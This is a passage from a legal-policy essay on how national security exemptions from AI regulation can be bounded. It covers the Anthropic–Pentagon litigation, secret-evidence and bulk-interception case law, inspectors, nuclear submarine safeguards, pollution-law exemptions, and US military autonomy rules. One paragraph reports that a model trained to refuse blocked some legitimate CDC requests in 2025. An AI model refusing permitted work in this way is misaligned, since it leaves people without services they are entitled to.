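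On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

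Both courts made provisional rulings. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

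On 27 August Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and there was no explanation in the record of which milder measures the government had considered. Lin also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

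The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that a supplier with no bad motive can still be a risk if it may manipulate a product to deny the military some of its functions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. The judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

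Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings overlap less than the headlines suggested. The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The rulings differ on why the government acted, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" supports Lin's finding of retaliation. But the Pentagon had demanded the same clause in all its AI contracts since January, which supports the majority's view that Anthropic's refusal itself was the cause.

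Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

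### What a contract can and cannot do

A supplier can set limits faster than a legislature can, and it may know better than anyone what its model does badly. Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare rested largely on such knowledge, so it is not meant to be permanent. The reason for it would disappear if the model became reliable enough. Anthropic's other restriction, on mass surveillance, protected only Americans, whereas human rights treaties also protect foreigners. But those treaties allow states to suspend the right to privacy in an emergency, so even a law that copied them strictly would not permanently ban mass surveillance.

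A contract is also difficult to enforce against a secretive customer. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. If it found out about one, it could only complain or end the contract. A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but this can block legitimate ones too. In 2025 the standard version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. This lends some support to the Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier's choices.

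The main weakness of a contract is that it binds only the parties who sign it. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions no longer apply to that work. If a statute had banned the same uses, the Pentagon could not have escaped the ban by changing suppliers, and no supplier would have lost business by insisting on it.

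The appeals court's ruling makes private limits even riskier. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that technology companies can no longer be sure which contract terms the government will treat as a security threat. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern. Most companies would probably drop a restriction rather than lose the US government as a customer.

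Constantin points out that a European company in Anthropic's position could rely only on its contract, because no AI regulator could take its side.

The Pentagon's objection to red lines set by private companies has merit beyond this dispute. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him, and another company might set its red lines to suit its investors. These are good reasons for legislators to set the lines themselves. If they banned the uses that worried Anthropic most, a clause permitting "all lawful uses" would be much less contentious because it would not cover those uses.

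## Independent review of secret uses

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and outsiders usually know even less than a supplier does about a security agency's software. This secrecy weakens every other limit on an exemption. A judge cannot decide whether a system is necessary without knowing what it does, and an expiry date achieves little if nobody can check that the agency stopped using the system. An independent reviewer needs access, under rules that keep the information from the agency's enemies. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly in cases about deportation and the interception of messages.

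### Secret evidence in court

ZZ, a dual French and Algerian national with a British wife and eight children, lived lawfully in the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2005. While he was in Algeria in 2005, the home secretary cancelled his right of residence, and officials refused him entry when he returned the next year. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can hear secret evidence.

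Two special advocates, lawyers with security clearance, represented ZZ in the closed sessions. They could speak to him freely until they saw the secret evidence, but afterwards they needed the tribunal's permission. This is a serious handicap, because if the evidence puts a man in a certain flat on a certain day, his advocate needs permission to ask him where he was. The tribunal dismissed the appeal and gave its reasons only in a secret judgment. In its public judgment, it acknowledged that ZZ had learned little of the case against him.

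*ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013) held that national courts may not presume that secrecy is justified. The government must prove that disclosure would harm state security. If it fails to prove this and still refuses to disclose its reasons, the court must decide the case on the disclosed material alone. The government may withhold evidence if disclosing it would be harmful, for example by endangering an informant or revealing a method of investigation, but the person concerned must always learn "the essence of the grounds". When the case returned to the English Court of Appeal, that court treated this as a minimum requirement (*ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*, Inner Temple Library, 2014).

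Hungary long resisted applying this rule outside cases about the free movement of EU citizens. PQ, a professional footballer from outside the EU, had lived there since 2005 and had two Hungarian children. When he applied for a settlement permit in 2020, a security agency said, without giving reasons, that he threatened national security. Its opinion bound the immigration authority, which could not see the information behind it. The authority refused the permit, then ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years.

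The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25* (2026), a press release on the case known as *Bukla*, explains why this procedure broke EU law. An authority may not expel an EU citizen's family member solely because of a binding opinion issued without reasons. It must examine the person's circumstances and whether expulsion is proportionate. The person must also learn the essence of the grounds and be able to use that information in court. Hungary had a public prosecutor read the secret file, but the judges held this was not enough because the prosecutor could not disclose anything to PQ.

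In an earlier ruling, in 2022, the EU court required Hungarian agencies to disclose the essence of their grounds for calling someone dangerous in asylum cases. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, reports that in several cases the agencies then issued new opinions that the person was no longer a risk. In others they disclosed as little as one sentence citing the criminal code. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has fought these cases in court. The reversals also do not show that every original opinion was unfounded, since the agencies may sometimes have given up a sound case to protect an informant.

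An unexplained risk score from an AI system would raise much the same difficulty as the Hungarian opinions. A person told only that software rated them 87 out of 100 would not know what to deny. In a 2022 ruling on air passenger screening, the EU court rejected self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because nobody might be able to explain a match to a passenger who wanted to challenge it.

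These rulings help people who know that a government has acted against them, such as PQ, who received a decision that he could take to court. But an intelligence service normally doesn't tell people that it has searched their messages.

### Safeguards from start to finish

The European Court of Human Rights considered bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). In bulk interception, an intelligence service copies the traffic on a communications link and searches it with selectors, such as a suspect's email address. Analysts can then read the messages that match.

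The Court accepted that states may intercept messages in bulk to find serious threats. But because the people affected cannot take part in the review, the Court required "end-to-end safeguards" covering three stages.

A body independent of the government must approve the interception operation before it starts. The body need not be a court, but it must know the purpose of the interception, the routes the service will probably tap and at least the categories of selectors.

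While the operation is running, an independent supervisor must be able to check whether each step is necessary and proportionate. The service must keep detailed records for this purpose. If a selector is linked to an identifiable person, the service must also record its reasons for using that selector and have someone else in the service verify them.

Afterwards, anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body, whether or not the service has notified them. That body must give reasons and be able to make binding orders, for example to stop the interception or delete messages. The Court thought this could protect people better than a duty to notify them, because a national security exception might leave such a duty with little practical effect.

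The British system failed at the first stage because a minister approved the warrants and applications did not have to indicate the categories of selectors. Supervision after approval was better. Analysts had to write down why each new selector was necessary and proportionate, and a commissioner who could audit these records praised their quality in 2016.

The same sequence would suit an AI system that searches for suspects. The authorising body would need to know what the model looks for and whose data it searches, as a judge does before police use live facial recognition. The judgment concerns the right to private life, so it would not require such checks for a program that plans ammunition deliveries. But its underlying principle, that secret powers need legal safeguards, applies to more than phone taps and emails. In April 2026 the Court found that Bulgaria's national security agency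 had processed personal data without a proper legal basis, according to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 153*.

### Ministerial certificates in Britain

Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018* uses a different kind of review. It lets an agency, or an organisation working with it, depart from certain duties if national security requires it. A minister may sign a certificate that is "conclusive evidence" of that need. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover data the agency does not yet hold.

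Under *Part 2 General processing* (2018), the part of the Act that applies to most organisations, the exemption can remove people's right to see their data and an organisation's duty to report data breaches to the regulator. The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data. One certificate listed in the ICO's *National security certificates* dates from July 2024 and covers organisations that work with MI5, the domestic intelligence service.

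The minister must send a copy of the certificate to the regulator, which publishes a record of it but may have to withhold the text. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which may cancel the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

The Upper Tribunal's *Robert Fryers & Anor v The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2024) shows what such an appeal can involve. Robert Fryers and Seamus Hogg, who were detained without trial in the 1970s, asked for their files in 2013 and received copies with large parts blacked out. Ministers certified that national security required the redactions. The government later withdrew those certificates, which ended the men's first appeals, and issued new certificates.

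In the second round, the judges read every disputed document line by line and questioned two police officers in closed session. They refused to appoint a special advocate because they thought they could test the evidence themselves. The men received a summary of the closed session and argued that they had already heard much of the secret evidence at their own detention hearings. The judges thought this likely, but found it reasonable for the minister to ask what the men still knew or held almost fifty years later.

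The tribunal dismissed both appeals in January 2024, more than ten years after the original requests. It had examined the evidence closely, but by law it could decide only whether the minister's view that disclosure would be dangerous was reasonable, not whether it was correct, and it gave her wide latitude.

Review by the tribunal would be a weak check on an AI system, because the tribunal would rule on whether the exemption was reasonable, not on whether the software worked. The published record is still more than Article 2(3) of the AI Act requires.

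### The modernised Convention 108

Convention 108, a data protection treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, lets a state declare whole areas, such as national security, outside its scope. *Convention 108+* (Council of Europe, 2018), a later version of the treaty, removes this option, so intelligence services and armies would have to comply unless the state made a specific exception.

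Article 11(3) allows generous exceptions for security and defence. A state may stop its data protection regulator from investigating or penalising security and defence services, if a law provides for this and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. But the services must remain subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law. The reviewer can therefore be a specialised body with security clearance instead of the ordinary regulator.

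The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* (2025) state that several duties continue under every exception. The use of data must be proportionate and secure, and people must have remedies. Intelligence services must also examine the likely effect on people's rights before they start using the data. For an AI system that uses personal data, this duty would be close to the rights assessment from which the AI Act exempts them.

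The treaty does not define "effective", so a state could set up a weak reviewer. According to the explanatory report, reproduced by GUARDINT, if a state limits its regulator's powers in this way, the services need not show that regulator that they comply. A state may also exempt its security work from evaluation by the treaty's own committee, so other governments might never learn how good the review is. In *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11* (2021), written at the invitation of the Council of Europe, Wetzling and Dietrich call some of the exceptions "remarkably broad" and want states to narrow them.

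The modernised treaty needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and Moldova's, in May 2026, was the 34th (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). But its text already shows that governments can agree to keep national security within a treaty's scope and protect secret work through narrower exceptions. Six years after that text was agreed, the Council of Europe left national security outside the scope of its AI convention.

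### Inspectors and parliamentary committees

An inspector with security clearance can choose what to examine without waiting for a complaint. The law gives the inspector access to an agency's staff and files, and the inspector reports the secret findings to the government and publishes the rest. The commissioner in *Big Brother Watch* worked roughly like this. Britain has since created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the agencies and also approves many of their warrants. The UK government's *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework* calls the country's independent oversight "unprecedented", but the government is not a neutral judge of its own system.

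An inspector who spends years with one agency may come to share its outlook, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a favourable report is deserved. A parliamentary committee is further from the agency and has its own democratic authority, but its members have less time and usually less technical knowledge, and the committee may depend on the government for access. In 2018 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the prime minister would not let it question the officers it wanted.

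| Design | What starts a review | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| British ministerial certificate | An appeal by someone directly affected | Cancel the certificate, if the minister had no reasonable grounds |
| Modernised Convention 108 | National law decides | National law decides, but the review must be independent and effective |
| Inspector with security clearance | The inspector's own plan, or a complaint | Read files and question staff; power to give orders varies by country |
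| Parliamentary committee | The committee's own decision | Question ministers and agencies, publish criticism, press for new laws |

For AI, an inspector seems the best starting point, because a faulty model can harm thousands of people who do not know it exists. The inspector would need the power to order an agency to stop using a system. A committee could then ask why the agency had bought it.

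### Secret software that its users cannot explain

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI worsens an old oversight problem. Secrecy already prevents the public, and often legislators, from seeing what security agencies do. Many AI models are also opaque, because even their users cannot say exactly why a model produced a particular result. An overseer who gets past the secrecy may therefore find that nobody at the agency can explain the decision.

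The British interception records illustrate the difficulty. An analyst who chooses an email address can write down why, but if a model chooses it from millions of others, the analyst may be able to write only that the model ranked it highly. The commissioner would then have no reasoning to assess.

Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which the president must approve and report to the congressional intelligence committees. This would make a senior official responsible, and legislators would learn that a system exists but not whether it works. Few members of Congress could find that out on their own.

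An opaque model is easier to test than to explain, and a reviewer can learn a good deal from its results without understanding how it works inside. An inspector can rerun a model's decision a thousand times with small changes to the facts, at least if the agency has kept the version it used. This is not possible with a human officer's decision, and people also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons.

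### What a reviewer would need

Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to decide which visa applicants to investigate as possible foreign agents. The reviewer would first need a record, dated before the first use, that states the model's purpose and names the threat, the data and the approving official. If the service later ran the model on a list of journalists, the reviewer could compare that use with the record.

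The service should also hand over test results for the version it uses, since an update can change how a model behaves. The tests should include applicants whose true status the service knows, because a list of the people the model flagged can reveal false alarms but not the foreign agents it missed.

Logs of what the model received, what it produced and what officers did next would let a small staff check a large operation. Suppose the model flags 20,000 applicants a year, and a reviewer picks 300 of those files at random. If officers had recorded a sound independent reason for investigating in all 300, the reviewer could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all flagged files lacked such a reason. If 1 per cent did lack one, a random sample of 300 would include none of those files only about 5 per cent of the time. The calculation holds even if the model is opaque,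 but it fails if the service leaves cases out of the log or chooses the files itself.

Officers should promptly report serious incidents, such as a false accusation or a model that accessed data it was not supposed to use. The reviewer needs technical staff who can question these reports and repeat the tests. The staff may also need the supplier's help. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out that governments increasingly buy data-mining and predictive tools from private companies such as Palantir. A company may regard its model as a trade secret, so the purchase contract should give the reviewer access from the start. Civio, which had no such right, spent years in court over the code of the BOSCO welfare program.

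Some overseers have already published reviews of how security agencies use AI. In December 2024, the US Justice Department's inspector general reported on AI adoption at the FBI, which is part of the US intelligence community. The FBI had taken initial steps to follow the community's ethics rules, but it had trouble recruiting specialists. It also could not always tell whether commercial software contained AI, because suppliers did not always disclose it, and any models an agency does not know about will be missing from the test results it gives an inspector.

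In 2022 the Dutch oversight committee, CTIVD, reviewed commercial tools that the country's two intelligence services used to search open sources automatically. It concluded that the law lacked adequate safeguards for such intrusive searches. Not all of the tools were AI in the modern sense, but the review shows that an overseer can publish a useful finding about secret work without naming a target. Both reviews dealt mainly with management and legal powers, so they provide little evidence of how often the systems were wrong.

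### Sources and methods

Agencies object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A foreign intelligence service that learned what behavior a model flags could train its agents to avoid it, and even a harmless-looking test result might reveal which languages or countries the model handles badly. The logs would be an especially attractive target because they would put the names of everyone the agency had searched for in one place.

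These are good reasons not to publish the records, but weaker reasons to keep them from a cleared reviewer. The Northern Irish tribunal read unredacted files that the minister said could identify informants. The British interception service kept a searchable record of its selectors for the commissioner to audit. A reviewer of AI systems could likewise read the logs on the agency's premises and take away only notes. The agency would first check the notes for secrets, but could not remove criticism.

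Information from foreign partners is harder to deal with, because a partner may share it on condition that nobody outside the agency sees it. If a model were trained on such information, the partner might object to any inspection of the model and share less in future. European services already face limits on such arrangements, because the Court in *Big Brother Watch* required independent control when a state passes intercepted material to foreign partners. A government could negotiate access for its AI reviewer before accepting the data, though a small country that depends heavily on American intelligence might have little bargaining power.

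Disclosing information to the person affected is riskier than showing the file to a reviewer, and sometimes revealing even the essence of the grounds for the decision would expose an informant. Where *ZZ* applies, the agency can still protect the informant by withholding it, but it may then lose the case.

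## Separate safety rules for exempt users

An inspector who can read an agency's secret files still needs a standard to judge the agency by. If the general AI law does not apply and nothing replaces it, the inspector may find that a model is wrong half the time but be unable to name a rule that this violates. Legislators could instead exempt the agency on condition that it follows separate rules giving similar protection. Article 2(13) of the AI Act takes this approach for some regulated products, and governments have tried versions of it for decades with nuclear fuel, pollution and military safety.

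### Submarine fuel

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not turn nuclear material into bombs. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The committee that negotiated the standard inspection agreement therefore had to decide how to treat material in such reactors, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023).

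Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than weapons. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that it will not use the material for weapons or break an earlier promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. The state and the IAEA must then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which normal safeguards will not apply. The IAEA must know the amount and composition of the material outside safeguards, but it has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified information about it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

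No country has yet run a submarine under paragraph 14. Australia plans to do so through AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. It wants to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. Its talks with the IAEA were still under way on 11 June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board by the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The mission's statements explain that the partners' treaty, in force since January 2025, bars them from transferring any nuclear material until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA.

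Critics think the paragraph is too generous. Rauf (2026) argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* that Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system, and that this involves thousands of kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. Australia replies that its fuel will arrive in welded reactor units and would need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. It says it does not have the plants to do this and will not seek them.

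Australia's reply addresses the immediate danger of diversion, but the length of the exemption remains a problem. The reactors are expected to run for the submarine's whole life without refuelling, so "until the use ends" could mean more than thirty years. How serious this problem is will depend largely on what Australia lets the inspectors check during that time. Australia says the arrangement will let the IAEA meet its technical objectives throughout. It also says the board will receive the text for "appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board must approve it.

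### Presidential exemptions from pollution law

American environmental statutes bind military bases but let the president exempt a particular one. Under the Clean Air Act, the president must find that an exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to a year, and renewing it requires a new finding. Each January the president must report the past year's exemptions to Congress and explain why each was granted. Lack of money is a valid reason only if the president asked Congress for the money and did not get it. The laws on water pollution and hazardous waste contain similar clauses.

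Presidents have used these clauses only a few times. In 1980 Jimmy Carter exempted Fort Allen in Puerto Rico from several pollution laws so the government could house Cuban and Haitian refugees there, and Ronald Reagan extended the exemption the next year. In 1995 Bill Clinton exempted a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, after former workers had sued over the burning of toxic waste. Later presidents renewed that exemption annually.

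The Groom Lake exemption excused the Air Force only from disclosing classified information about the base, so the rules on handling waste still applied. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base, but the public could not read its findings. An AI exemption could likewise waive the publication of test results but still require the tests.

The Pentagon found yearly exemptions impractical for routine training, and from 2002 it asked Congress for permanent changes instead. Congress agreed to some, including looser rules on harm to migratory birds and marine mammals. An agency could likewise lobby to remove a time limit on its AI exemption.

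The use of a separate Clean Air Act clause suggests that these exemptions were rare more because presidents held back than because the law constrained them. The clause lets the president exempt private plants from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time, if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security justifies it. No president used it before 2025. Donald Trump then exempted well over a hundred plants, including coal-fired power stations and chemical factories, after the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to apply by email. The president must report exemptions to Congress, but nobody outside the executive branch has to approve them in advance.

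### Matching civilian safety in British defence

The UK Ministry of Defence takes a more flexible approach. Where it is exempt from health, safety or environmental law, its policy is to set its own standards that, so far as is reasonably practicable, produce results at least as good as the law requires. In British safety law, "reasonably practicable" means that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly out of proportion to the risk.

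Separate rules suit an army because it can reach the same level of safety by other means. A tank cannot have all the safety features of a lorry, but its crew can train more and drive it on closed roads. Similarly, a defence ministry could make up for an AI system's lack of a stop button by limiting where the system operates.

The policy's value depends on how well compliance is checked. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Contractors and officials had finished a formal safety case for the aircraft the year before, but it missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry later created a more independent aviation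 regulator, now part of its Defence Safety Authority, but the regulator still belongs to the ministry and the policy is not a statute.

It would also be harder to check whether a ministry matches civilian results for AI than for vehicles. The ministry can compare its accident rate with that of a haulage company, but nobody publishes the error rates of most civilian AI systems. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy for high-risk systems and rarely gives a number. Unless a ministry also had to meet specific testing duties, it could claim to match the civilian standard and nobody could prove it wrong.

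### The American framework and its repeal

The closest AI counterpart was the Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied to national security systems, which the ordinary federal rules on government AI leave out. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone, and removing humans from decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

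For other high-impact uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep humans in charge of it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these practices for a particular system after determining in writing that the practice would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies also had to keep inventories of their high-impact uses and report on them, mainly to the White House.

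The framework lasted less than two years. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* rescinded the memorandum the framework was based on, along with "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework to protect fundamental rights.

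The new text still requires agencies to test their AI systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable, and it bars them from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. The memorandum also ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy must be consistent with the ordinary federal rules as far as is "appropriate". If written carefully, it could restore much of what the old framework required, but the administration does not seem to have published it.

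One part of the memorandum is as strict as any of the older regimes. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies, that no supplier may be able to disable a military AI system, recalls the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency head may grant an exception for at most a year, and must personally report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The administration evidently considers expiry dates and prompt reports workable in national security, at least for rules that restrict the choice of supplier.

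### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has had separate rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons but requires them all to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

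Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds and attacks enemy vehicles on its own. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that the drone is designed to finish its attack within the area and time its commander intends, and otherwise to stop or request new instructions. The Army must then test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it. Before soldiers receive it, three senior officials must approve it again and confirm that the Army can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. If the Army later changes the algorithm or the intended targets substantially, the drone needs a new review.

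Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, including guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons technically capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of the policy on how soldiers use them. A commander would need approval to depart from that policy, but the weapon itself might not prevent unapproved use.

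The directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" and sets no time limit for the waiver. But the waiver covers only the review and its criteria, so on paper the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality remain. This division is sensible because senior officials may be slow to meet in a war, and an untested weapon can kill the soldiers who use it.

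Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2023 Breaking Defense quoted an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had needed it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon then declined to discuss any particular weapon. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Legislators can therefore learn about waivers even though the directive does not require officials to report them to Congress.

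The directive binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA, the police or border guards, as Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes. It also leaves out cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons, which probably include software that recommends targets to a human. That gap matters more now that troops have used AI models to help identify likely targets in the war with Iran, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. NOTUS adds that this use came under scrutiny after an American strike on a girls' school, which the military had mistaken for one of its targets, reportedly because of outdated data.

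The 2026 memorandum also required the Pentagon to update the directive by early September and review it every year. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rushed rewrite that cut testing or weakened human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human "in the loop", but that overstates the human role, since the directive expressly allows for weapons that choose their targets after activation.

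The Pentagon does not seem to have published the update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules. A yearly review could keep them current, but it also gives the Pentagon a regular chance to weaken them. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the last revision for replacing "shall" with "will", which sounds less binding, though an official said the change followed house style. The wording matters less than who controls it, because a defense secretary can rewrite even a firmly worded directive.

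### The 2027 defence bill

A statute would be harder to rewrite than the Pentagon's directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. The text largely follows a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The rules would make the Pentagon's existing review law and explain human judgment in more detail than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and it would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

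The draft also bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and creates a central record of failures and near misses. This record could be especially useful to a reviewer, since one unit's near miss may warn another unit that uses the same software. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to do the testing the law would require.

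The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the Pentagon update its own directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would also have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that helps plan attacks or recommend targets. These guidelines would address the directive's gap on targeting software, though the Pentagon would decide how strict they are.

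The Senate provisions do not appear to have become law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong guardrails in the final act. If the two chambers settle on the House version, the Pentagon will keep most of its control over the rules.

### Military AI rules in Europe

Europe has no binding code for the military systems that the AI Act excludes. The closest thing is the EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people, but governments can still develop such weapons with their own money.

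NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require clear human responsibility and "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares them with the British ministry's AI rules, which require "appropriate human oversight". Both standards let the people they govern decide what is "appropriate", as the American directive does.

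European governments had assumed that weapons bought from the United States would comply with the shared principles, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute. The institute now sees American policy as putting speed ahead of many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. A European army that relied on American testing would therefore need its own rules. It could write them into its purchase contracts without waiting for an EU law.

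### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Legal force | Who can grant a departure | When it ends | Who outside the agency learns of it | Return to the general rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 14 | Binding agreement with the IAEA | The state and the IAEA, by agreement | When the military use ends | The IAEA | Automatic when the material returns to peaceful use |
| US pollution laws, for federal facilities | Statute | The president | After a year, unless renewed | Congress | Automatic when the exemption expires |
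| UK defence safety policy | Ministry policy | The ministry judges what is practicable | No date | Nobody, under the policy itself | No separate rule |
| US framework of 2024, now rescinded | Presidential policy | An agency's chief AI officer | When the officer revoked the waiver, if not before | The White House | When a system stopped being a national security system |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Pentagon policy | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | No date | Congress, under separate laws | No rule |

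The AI regimes contain more detailed safety duties than the older ones but have a weaker legal basis. Paragraph 14 does not cover how to build a safe submarine reactor, but Australia cannot change it alone. The American framework covered bias, testing and training, but a president ended it with a signature. Legislators who want separate rules for exempt users should therefore put at least the main duties in a statute and leave the technical detail to the ministry.

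Directive 3000.09 has no rule on return. If the Army gave its drone to the border police, the directive would stop applying, and no general American law on autonomous weapons would apply instead.

### Counting software

Nuclear safeguards depend on material not being in two places at once. If a country declares 500 kilograms of enriched uranium and puts 200 into submarines, inspectors can look for the other 300. A shortfall suggests that someone has diverted material or made an accounting error.

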